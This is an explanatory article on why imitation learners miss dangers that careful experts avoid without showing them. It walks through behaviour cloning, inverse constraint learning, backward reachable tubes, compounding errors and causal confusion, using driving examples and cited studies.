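# What imitation learners miss when experts avoid dangers without showing them

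## What does a demonstration record, and what does it leave out?

Imitation learning trains a system to act by having it reproduce an expert's recorded behaviour. The expert may be a person, such as a driver whose car logs every turn of the wheel, or an existing computer program. Engineers first applied imitation learning to driving in the late 1980s, and they now also use it for robot arms, video games and text generation. When a job involves danger, good experts mostly stay out of trouble. They slow down before anything has gone wrong, so the recording shows an uneventful journey. It may not show what the danger was, what signs revealed it, or which action would have led to it.

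People use demonstrations because the main alternative, reinforcement learning, is hard. There, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and the system learns by trial and error what scores well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that reward functions are difficult to write, that systems can exploit them in unintended ways, and that trial and error can be costly or unsafe. Showing the task is often easier, but demonstrations don't include scores. In the standard formal setting, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024) lay out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the learner receives what the expert encountered and did, but no information about how good or bad the outcomes were.

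### Learning by copying

A state is the information the learner receives about the situation at one moment, such as a camera image and the current speed. An action is what the expert did in that state, such as choosing a steering angle and a target speed. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of these states and actions. The learner has to acquire a policy, which is a rule that maps a state to an action.

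The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the whole problem as prediction: given the state, predict the expert's action. Gammelli and colleagues break it into four steps. Someone collects a dataset of expert demonstrations, chooses a model to serve as the policy (nowadays usually a neural network), chooses a loss, meaning a number that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and then adjusts the model until the loss is as small as it will go. The standard loss, as Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive it, is

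$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, a list of pairs that each hold a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took in it. The model's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, the policy they produce is $\pi_\theta$, and the probability that this policy gives to the expert's action in that state is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The sum runs over every pair in the dataset. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign turns the total into a penalty. A pair adds about 0.1 to the penalty when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the total by raising the probability of the expert's actions.

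Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, shows that the best policy under this loss gives each action the same probability it has in the demonstrations, given what the learner can observe. A learner would reach this policy with unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect optimisation. Real training falls short of it, and small errors can compound until the learner is in situations the expert never met.

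### A driver passes a parked van

Suppose a driver is going down a residential street at 30 mph. A van is parked at the kerb on the left. The driver slows to 24 mph, moves half a metre towards the middle of the road, passes the van and drives on. No child appears. A simple log of those seconds might look like this.

| Time | Camera image | Speed | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | van 36 m ahead, empty pavement | 30 mph | 0° |
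| 1.0 s | van 23 m ahead | 28 mph | 4° right |
| 2.0 s | van 11 m ahead | 26 mph | 4° left |
| 3.0 s | van alongside | 24 mph | 0° |
| 5.0 s | open road, nobody on it | 27 mph | 4° left |

The descriptions in the image column are there for human readers. The file itself holds pixels.

Real logs follow the same pattern, with more rows and often more columns. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car that a person steers with a gamepad while the system stores a small camera frame ten times a second, along with the steering and speed. The full dataset has 19,206 frames, a little over half an hour of driving. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes a richer dataset, with six cameras around the car, satellite positioning, speed, pedals, steering angle, turn signal and gear. The turn signal comes closest to recording intent, but it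 shows only what the driver is about to do, not why.

At least five things that mattered to the driver are missing from the log of the van.

**The cue.** The image shows the van along with hedges, road markings and sky, but nothing marks the van as what the driver responded to. The van is a latent hazard, a feature of the scene that could become a threat but has not yet. Picking out such hazards is part of what driving researchers call hazard perception. The cue may also be absent from the file. The driver may have heard children's voices, or glimpsed feet under the van that a small camera frame reduces to a smudge. Yu notes that when an expert acts on information missing from the record, the learner can recover how often each action accompanies each recorded history, but this may differ from the rule the expert followed.

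Simulators can make this worse. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated driving experts that see far more than the learner, including what is hidden behind other objects. Such an expert could slow for the van when a child is behind it and hold its speed when there is none. The learner would then receive the same image paired with two different actions.

A log of a demonstration leaves out events that the driver expected but that never happened. Suppose the driver slowed because a child might run out, and no child did. The later frames show what happened next, which was only an empty road, and not what the driver thought might happen.

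**The rejected option.** The driver could have held 30 mph on the same line but ruled that out, perhaps without conscious thought. Behaviour cloning receives only the action taken. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the learner gets the label "turn right" and nothing about the left turn. They contrast this with knowledge distillation, in which one neural network trains on the full output of another and might receive "80% right, 20% left". Even that fuller label would not show that holding 30 mph beside the van is dangerous. A low percentage would mean that the expert seldom does it, and experts seldom do many harmless things.

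Suppose the driver needs one second to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops in about 19 metres from 24 mph and about 26 metres from 30 mph. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the slower car stops about a metre short, while the faster one is still doing about 21 mph when it reaches the child. The file contains none of these consequences. Yu formally distinguishes reproducing behaviour from comparing options. Reproducing behaviour requires the probability of an action $A$ given the history $H$ that the learner has received. Comparing options requires $P(Y \mid H, do(A = a))$, the probability of an outcome $Y$ given that history if somebody sets the action to $a$, including actions that the expert did not take.

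A safety margin is the spare distance, time or reversibility that someone keeps in case a latent hazard materialises. The five rows show that the driver slowed by 6 mph and moved over half a metre, but not why the driver chose those margins instead of 10 mph and a whole metre. Oncoming traffic may have limited the sideways move, and a car close behind may have limited the braking. Or the driver may have thought a child was unlikely to be there on a school day. All of these explanations fit the same five rows, but each would call for a different margin on another street.

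When a driver slows and moves sideways to avoid a danger, the log records both actions, and a learner can copy them. But the log doesn't record the reason for them, so it doesn't show when the driver should slow again. A driver who slowed for a speed bump and steered round a pothole could have produced much the same log. Other avoidances leave less evidence. If a driver stays behind a cyclist because a bend hides the oncoming lane, the log shows steady following, just as it would if the driver were in no hurry.

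### Fatal and pointless actions cost the same

Training raises the probability of the expert's action, which lowers the total probability of everything else. But the loss contains no term for harm, so training does not fill the gap by itself. Suppose there are three things the driver could have done on approaching the van, and two policies that have learned the expert's choice equally well.

| Action on approaching the van | Policy A | Policy B |
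|---|---|---|
| Ease to 24 mph and move out (the expert's action) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold 30 mph on the same line | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Stop behind the van and wait, with the road clear | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Loss for this state | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Policies A and B give the expert's action the same probability, but A is nine times as likely as B to choose the action that kills a child if one steps out, while B is nine times as likely as A to wait behind a parked van for no reason. Their loss is identical because it depends only on the probability of the expert's action. Training updates also ignore this difference in danger. In a model that uses the standard softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, the downward push on the score of an action the expert didn't choose equals the probability the model currently gives that action. Two such actions with equal probability therefore get equal pushes,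 whatever their consequences.

An even simpler version of behaviour cloning, the most basic according to Foster and colleagues, counts the steps at which the policy picks a different action from the expert's. Holding 30 mph and stopping for no reason each add one to the count.

In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) label possible driving actions as unsafe, safe or reasonable. Unsafe actions would probably end in a collision, a broken rule or a hazardous interaction. Safe actions are legal and physically harmless, but no reasonable driver would choose them. Waiting behind the van is safe in this sense. Patrikar and colleagues observe that ordinary driving data pairs sensor readings with the driver's choices and gives no direct supervision about what to avoid. They also note that a car that never moves is very safe but is not driving competently, which is why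 the split between safe and reasonable matters.

Many driving models output continuous quantities such as a steering angle or a planned path. Their loss is often the squared distance between the model's output and the expert's, which raises the same difficulty because it depends only on the size of the error. The driver moved out by 0.5 metres. A policy that moves out by 0.2 metres and one that moves out by 0.8 are both wrong by 0.3, so both have a loss of 0.09. The first passes closer to whatever the van hides, but on a narrow road with a lorry coming the other way, the second might be the dangerous one.

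Staying close to the expert's path does not guarantee safety either. *ReWorld* (2026) points out that a planned trajectory near the expert's can still hit something or leave the drivable area, and that standard imitation does little to distinguish between such nearby trajectories. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched systematically for bad paths near the expert's. They compared a large stock of candidate paths with the expert's path in each training scene and kept those that were, on average, between 0.3 and 1 metre away and received a score of zero from an automatic evaluator. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of the training samples. The evaluator replays recorded traffic, so the other road users do not react to the new path, and its zeros are failures by its own rules. Even so, the result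 suggests that driving scenes commonly contain a bad path within a metre of a good one.

The loss also gives every recorded state equal weight. At ten frames a second, the three-second approach to the van takes up 30 rows in a half-hour log of 18,000, and each counts only as much as a row of empty road. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in robot arms in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*. When a robot stacks cubes, the moment just before it closes its gripper looks uneventful, but a small error then can spoil the grasp, while a similar error earlier in the reach is often recoverable.

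A learner that copied the expert perfectly in every state would not need to know the expert's reasons. Leaving them out of the demonstrations matters when the learner still makes mistakes after training, because nothing in the loss steers it towards harmless ones.

### Bad teachers and missing lessons

Two better-known problems with demonstrations resemble this one but call for different remedies. One is that experts make mistakes. Sagheb and Losey study people who teach a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes miss the puck. They treat each recorded action as the intended action plus an error, and let the learner consider every action within some radius of the recorded one as possibly the intended one. This is sensible for clumsy teachers, and Sagheb and Losey advise a smaller radius for skilled ones. But the driver beside the van made no mistake, and an action slightly different from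 the recorded one may be exactly what the driver had decided against.

A learner can also lack information because nobody demonstrated the task at all. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city by copying an expert's turns, then comes to an intersection the expert never visited. Demonstrations at that intersection would help directly. By contrast, the street with the van is already in the data, and the driver handled it well. Another hundred careful passes would add more examples of slowing down, but none would show a child or a collision, or record what the driver was thinking.

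A record of skilled, uneventful behaviour leaves out information, from the cue the expert noticed to the reason for the safety margin. How much of this can a learner infer from what the expert did, and how could people record the rest?

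## Can the danger be inferred from the expert's behaviour alone?

A learner can recover some of the missing information if it also knows what the expert was trying to achieve. It can then look for places where the expert gave something up, possibly to avoid a danger. Several methods based on this idea recover dangers fairly well in simple settings. But they miss any danger the expert could avoid without giving anything up, and the boundary they find depends on the vehicle the expert was driving.

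### What 300 uneventful visits prove

Suppose a log contains 300 approaches to a parked van, and no driver held 30 mph past it. If drivers independently held 30 mph with probability $p$ on each approach, the chance that none did so in 300 approaches would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The learner can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that drivers do this less than about 1% of the time.

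Drug researchers use the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial had. They call it the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of observations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that a side effect's absence from a trial does not show that the drug is free of side effects.

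For driving, the larger problem is that harmless actions can be just as rare as dangerous ones. If no driver stopped behind the van and waited, the same 1% limit applies to stopping, and with 3,000 approaches both limits fall to 0.1%. The figure of 300 is also generous, since no two camera images are identical and someone must decide which approaches count as the same situation.

### Looking for what the expert gave up

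It is surprising that a driver who wants to get home never holds 30 mph, which would get them there sooner, but not that they never stop, which would get them there later. Inverse constraint learning uses this difference. Given a reward that somebody has supplied, it searches for behaviour that would have scored better than the expert's, and infers a constraint, meaning a rule that forbids certain states or actions, to explain why the expert didn't choose that behaviour.

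*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for inferring dangers from the routes an expert chose. It assumes that the expert took the best-scoring permitted route, and that the learner knows how routes are scored and how the vehicle moves. Any better-scoring route that the vehicle could have driven must then break an unknown constraint, or the expert would have taken it. The method divides space into cells and samples better-scoring routes at random. A solver then looks for a map in which every cell the expert crossed is safe and every sampled route crosses at least one unsafe cell.

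In their smallest example, the map is a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped unsafe area. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce this to 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the cells the expert visited are safe. If the learner also takes into account the more efficient routes that the expert passed up, 3 maps remain. No further demonstration could separate these three, because every more efficient route that passes through one of the two cells still in doubt also passes through the other.

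Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit on what the learner can infer. To be certain that a particular state is unsafe, the learner needs a route that the expert would have preferred if it were safe, and on which only that state could be unsafe. Such a route has to enter the unsafe area and leave it at the next time step. If the vehicle moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, the learner can therefore be certain only about unsafe states within $\Delta x$ of the boundary. If the expert minimises distance and drives straight past a danger, the learner may not be able to identify any unsafe state there, because no shorter route exists.

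People don't drive optimally, so Chou and colleagues also tested their method on human steering recorded in a driving simulator. They treated routes with a cost below 90% of the human's as definitely unsafe. For routes between 90% and 100%, they assigned a probability of being unsafe, which decreased as the cost increased. The method still produced a usable map, though with the highest error of all their experiments.

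Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the puzzle with probabilities. They model an expert who usually, but not always, picks high-reward trajectories:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every permitted trajectory. Forbidding something removes trajectories from $Z$, which makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The best constraint removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

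Suppose that, from the reward alone, the model predicts that drivers will stay at 30 mph past the van 80% of the time, slow to 24 mph 15% of the time and stop 5% of the time. Every driver in the log slowed to 24 mph.

| Constraint | Hold 30 mph | Ease to 24 mph | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Forbid stopping | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Forbid holding 30 mph | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
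| Forbid both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding 30 mph makes the drivers' choice five times as probable, while forbidding stopping hardly changes its probability. We can therefore use the reward to identify 30 mph as the dangerous action. We couldn't do this by counting actions, because neither one appears in the log.

The bottom row shows a problem with relying on fit alone, because forbidding both actions fits best. Scobee and Sastry point out that with a free choice of constraints, the best fit always forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. They therefore add one small constraint at a time, beginning with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the fit improves by less than a threshold, which takes judgement to set. In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares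 and marked three that were clear.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address the same over-caution by using many tasks that share one constraint. A kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If one task takes an expert safely through a region that other tasks avoid, the learner can no longer forbid that region. Their method alternates between two optimisations:

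$$\text{Inner:}\quad \pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\, J(\pi, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat c) \le \delta \quad \text{for each task } k$$

$$\text{Outer:}\quad \hat c = \arg\max_{c}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^E_k, c)\,\right]$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the total of $f$ that a policy $\pi$ collects on an average trip. There are $K$ tasks, $r_k$ is the reward for task $k$, and $\pi^E_k$ is the expert's policy for it. The function $c$ puts a charge on each state, $\hat c$ is the current guess at it, and $\delta$ is a small allowance. The inner step finds the highest-scoring policy that respects the current guess. The outer step finds the charges that cost these policies as much as possible and the expert as little as possible. (The full version averages over the policies from all earlier rounds.)

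In the van example, the first guess includes no penalties, so the inner step produces a policy that holds 30 mph. The outer step compares this policy with the expert and adds a penalty for being beside the van at 30 mph, which the policy does and the expert doesn't. The next policy might pass at 28 mph, so the outer step would penalise that too. The two steps repeat until the best permitted policy behaves like the expert.

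Danger can be inferred from the expert's behaviour only if the assumed reward is correct. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) assume that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. They note that if the expert departs from it for another reason, the method marks the states the expert skipped as unsafe. For example, a driver who slows down to read house numbers would teach the learner that driving at normal speed on that street is unsafe.

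### The point of no return

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods recover the backward reachable tube, which is larger than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which the catastrophe has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The tube contains those states and every state from which the catastrophe has become unavoidable, such as a car travelling towards a tree at 15 metres per second from one metre away.

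A state is safe if some way of driving from it keeps the car out of the failure set $F$ forever, even under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind or poor grip. The tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(F)$, is the set of all unsafe states.

Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma that two experts with the same goals have the same optimal policies if one performs as well as possible without ever entering $F$ and the other does so without ever entering $\mathrm{BRT}(F)$. Avoiding the tube means avoiding $F$, because $F$ is part of the tube. Avoiding $F$ also requires staying out of the tube, because from there the car would end up in $F$. Both experts are therefore choosing the best from the same set of policies, and no number of safe demonstrations can show a learner which of the two it is watching.

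Their theorem then establishes that one round of learning returns the tube exactly, provided that two assumptions hold. Every optimisation must be exact, and the expert must follow the unique "soft-optimal" policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert prefers better actions but occasionally takes every action that isn't fatal. In the first round the learner has no constraint, so its policy sometimes visits every state, including those in the tube. The best possible classifier for telling learner and expert apart gives each state the score

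$$\hat c_1(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. The expert never enters the tube, so inside it the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Outside it the expert turns up at least occasionally, so the score is finite. The states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

Human drivers are not soft-optimal. A soft-optimal driver would sometimes pass a tree with a centimetre to spare, since that is still outside the tube, but a careful driver never does. A method that learned from careful drivers would therefore probably forbid their safety margin along with the tube. Qadri and colleagues accept that it is hard to guarantee that an expert visits every safe state, and argue that many tasks together cover more of them. But extra tasks would not add these close passes if careful drivers keep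 their distance from trees on every trip.

The experiments used a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to get around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction sharply, and a sluggish version had less than half that control. For each version, Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and destinations, and ran Kim and colleagues' method on them. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which they computed numerically. The forbidden region stayed close to the obstacle for the agile car and extended well beyond it for the sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations rarely reached. They add that earlier research mostly used agile systems, whose tube is nearly the same as the failure set,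 which made the difference easy to miss.

### A constraint learned on a dry road

The difference matters when conditions change, because the tube depends on what the vehicle can do. Take a car driving at a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 15 m/s, about 34 mph, with dry-road braking of 7.5 m/s², the point of no return is 15 metres from the wall. On a wet road that halves the braking to 3.75 m/s², it is 30 metres from the wall. The wall hasn't moved, but the tube is twice as long.

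Suppose a learner has inferred its constraint from demonstrations on the dry road, and somebody uses that constraint on the wet road to check whether the car's current state is safe. At 15 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, the car passes the check. But even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall at $\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 3.75 \times 20}$, or about 8.7 m/s. If it brakes only at the constraint's limit of 15 metres, it hits the wall at about 10.6 m/s.

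A planner that models the wet brakes can avoid this crash with the same constraint. It would plan ahead to stay out of the dry-road tube, and so start braking 30 metres away. Qadri and colleagues conclude that this kind of replanning tends to be too cautious. Any policy that stays out of the old tube also stays out of the failure set, but it may avoid states that are safe for the new vehicle, and sometimes no policy can satisfy the old constraint. For example, a constraint learned on the wet road forbids a car on a dry road from being 20 metres away at 15 m/s, though the car could stop with 5 metres to spare.

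As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics, such as different vehicles or road conditions, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. They leave this for future work. The dynamics might have to vary a great deal. In the wall example, the states forbidden on both the dry and the wet road still begin 15 metres from the wall, and the overlap would shrink to the wall itself only if some demonstrations came from a vehicle that could stop almost instantly.

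The theory is more encouraging for learners that infer the expert's reward instead of a constraint. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave the reward ambiguous, but demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. The paper also presents algorithms for choosing the dynamics under which the expert should demonstrate next.

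The tube is more useful to learn for some purposes. Yang and Sibai use it to build a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's action as little as possible when the action would lead somewhere unsafe. The filter needs the tube because it has to act before failure becomes unavoidable. In four simulated tasks, including steering a car round an obstacle and keeping a drone off the ground, their filter beat two earlier methods and came close to one trained on the true safety labels.

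### Dangers that leave no trace

Even a perfect learner with the right reward cannot infer some dangers from the expert's behaviour, including those the expert was never tempted towards. Scobee and Sastry found an example in a simulated grid where the agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The true rules forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method never discovered this rule, because an agent heading right has no use for such a move, so the rule wasn't needed to explain its absence.

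A driver with a clear lane has no reason to mount the pavement. The reward alone explains why the log contains no driving on pavements, so the learner infers no constraint. The missing constraint matters only when something like a fallen tree blocks the lane and the pavement becomes the quickest way past. Demonstrations of other tasks can help if they show drivers resisting a similar temptation, such as by waiting behind a blockage when they could have gone round it on the pavement.

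Other dangers depend on events that never occurred in the data. Qadri and colleagues' lemma assumes that an expert who enters the tube will fail. That is true if disturbances are always the worst possible, but here the disturbance is a child running out from behind a van, and usually there is no child. A careless driver can pass vans at 30 mph for years without an accident, and a learner that treats these passes as safe demonstrations will classify 30 mph beside a van as safe. By the rule of three, 300 passes without a child running out show only that the chance is below about 1% per pass, and a chance near 1% would be far too high.

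A careful driver's record is better because it shows the driver slowing down, which the learner can try to explain. But the learner only gets a rule about speed beside vans, and learns nothing about the children who might be behind them. It has no particular reason to slow down for a builder's skip that hides the pavement just as well.

### What the 2026 methods need besides demonstrations

Three methods from 2026 learn about safety from examples, and each needs something more than a record of what the expert did.

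Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations but assume a known reward and a near-optimal expert. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to the actions in short stretches of the expert's behaviour and simulates what would have happened. If one of these counterfactuals earns more reward than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as an example of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that this inference is correct if the expert is perfectly optimal and the simulation is accurate, because such an expert would have chosen the higher-reward actions if they had been safe.

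On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the unsafe region CF-KKT learned and the true one averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest competing method averaged 0.425, although it was also given data that could include unsafe behaviour. A planner using CF-KKT's maps was in the unsafe region for 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for the competing method. On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than the same competing method.

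In the van example, a model of motion learned from uneventful drives contains no children, so a simulated car that holds 30 mph gets past the van safely and arrives sooner. CF-KKT would label this drive unsafe only because the expert didn't choose it. No simulated accident supports the label, so its accuracy depends on the driver having slowed for a good reason.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which penalises unfamiliar states rather than trying to recover the constraint. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the learner receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one, so that a large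 reward is less likely to make it depart from the expert's behaviour. SafeQIL needs to observe the task reward and to practise in the environment, where it can make unsafe moves while learning.

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares the human, SafeQIL, and the underlying learning algorithm without the safety component. Safety cost counts violations, so lower is better.

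| Task | Human cost | SafeQIL cost | Cost with no safety component | Human reward | SafeQIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 0 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 0 | 29.3 | 392.2 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 | 70.1 | 299.3 | 14.1 | −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 | 57.2 | 245.4 | 7.5 | −0.6 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by between 30% and 92%, but its cost stayed well above the human's, which was zero. It matched the human's reward only on the circling task, and its reward was negative on the last two tasks. Results on the button task also varied widely between training runs. Part of the difficulty may be that SafeQIL treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, and with only 40 demonstrations, many harmless states are unfamiliar.

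*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) needs neither rewards nor practice, but it does need unsafe examples. The method starts with a large collection of successful trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, and a small set that someone has labelled successful but unsafe, such as drives that ran red lights. It learns a cost function that tends to give trajectories in the unsafe set higher total costs than those in the mixed collection. It then trains a policy by behaviour cloning, with an added penalty for actions that this function predicts will lead to high costs later.

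Across six simulated tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 while keeping its reward high. Burnwal and colleagues also reduced the number of unsafe trajectories from 50 to 5 on one task. Performance fell gradually as the number shrank, because the smaller sets covered fewer of the ways to go wrong.

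## Why do copied actions fail near danger, and do demonstrations made there help?

Careful experts spend little time close to danger, so their demonstrations contain few examples of what to do there. A learner can still end up there, because small errors can carry it into situations the expert never entered, or because it can rely on the wrong cue and fail to act when the real one appears. In experiments, collecting expert actions closer to the danger has greatly reduced collisions with visible obstacles, but it helps much less with dangers that never materialise.

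### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains on the states an expert visited, but once the learner is driving, its own actions determine what it meets next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the camera shows a view the expert rarely had, which makes another error more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

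$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the total cost of a trip of $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, the learner's is $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's average error rate in the states the expert visited.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so $T$ is 600, and the learner errs once in 10,000 decisions, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. That is an average of 0.06 errors per trip. If each error put the car off the road for one step, it would spend an average of 0.06 steps per trip off the road. If the first error instead put it off the road for the rest of the trip, and errors were equally likely at every step, the average would be about 18 steps. In the worst case, errors all occur at the first step of a trip. The car then has a 6% chance of spending all 600 steps off the road, for an average of 36 steps,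 which equals $T^2\varepsilon$. Doubling the trip to two minutes would raise this worst case to 144 steps.

The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs one second, or ten steps, to correct a mistake, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.6. Near danger, $u$ can be far larger. Once a car is in the backward reachable tube, even the expert can't prevent the crash, so a single wrong action at the tube's edge can add cost for the whole remaining trip.

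Ross and colleagues saw the effect of missing examples in two video games. In a racing game, a person steered a kart round a track floating in space. A learner that copied this person did not improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against obstacles, because no demonstration showed what to do that close to one.

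The problem persists in recent work. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot by behaviour cloning on successful runs from one environment. The robot collided in 5.3% of test runs there and in 30.7% of runs in the hardest of three test environments.

### Longer trips matter less than researchers thought

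Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the squared growth is not inevitable. It applies to a learner that merely counts errors. For a learner that uses the logarithmic loss, and an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is a reward, so higher is better, and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. $R$ is the range of possible total rewards for a trip, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the trip does not appear in the formula, but $R$ grows with it if every step can earn a reward. The bound then grows in proportion to the length, not its square, as long as the learner uses the same model at every step.

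The proof treats each trip as a whole. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both are on the same path, so the chance of any disagreement during a trip is the same whichever is driving. A learner that disagrees on few of the expert's trips will therefore disagree on few of its own. Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall hardly changed as runs got longer in a simulated walking task and an Atari game.

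This result is reassuring about long trips but less so about rare disasters. For a learner that chooses from a million policies and has 10,000 demonstrations, the formula allows a shortfall of about 1.4% of $R$ at 95% confidence. If a fatal crash sets the size of $R$, the guarantee still permits one on roughly every 70th trip. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, which can represent vastly more than a million policies. The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues note that when it can't, some error remains however much data there is, and for an error-counting learner the resulting shortfall can still grow with the length of the trip.

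### Braking because the brake light is on

A learner can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees only the road. Both do well in training, but when driving, the first model brakes only if the light is already on. Since the light comes on only when the car brakes, the model never starts braking for a pedestrian. Causal confusion is this reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it.

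De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. They trained two learners with the same type of network on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The learner with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played.

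They also reproduce an earlier result by Dequan Wang and others, which compared a driving model that received the car's recent path with one that did not, in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

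The model that predicted recorded driving better drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often.

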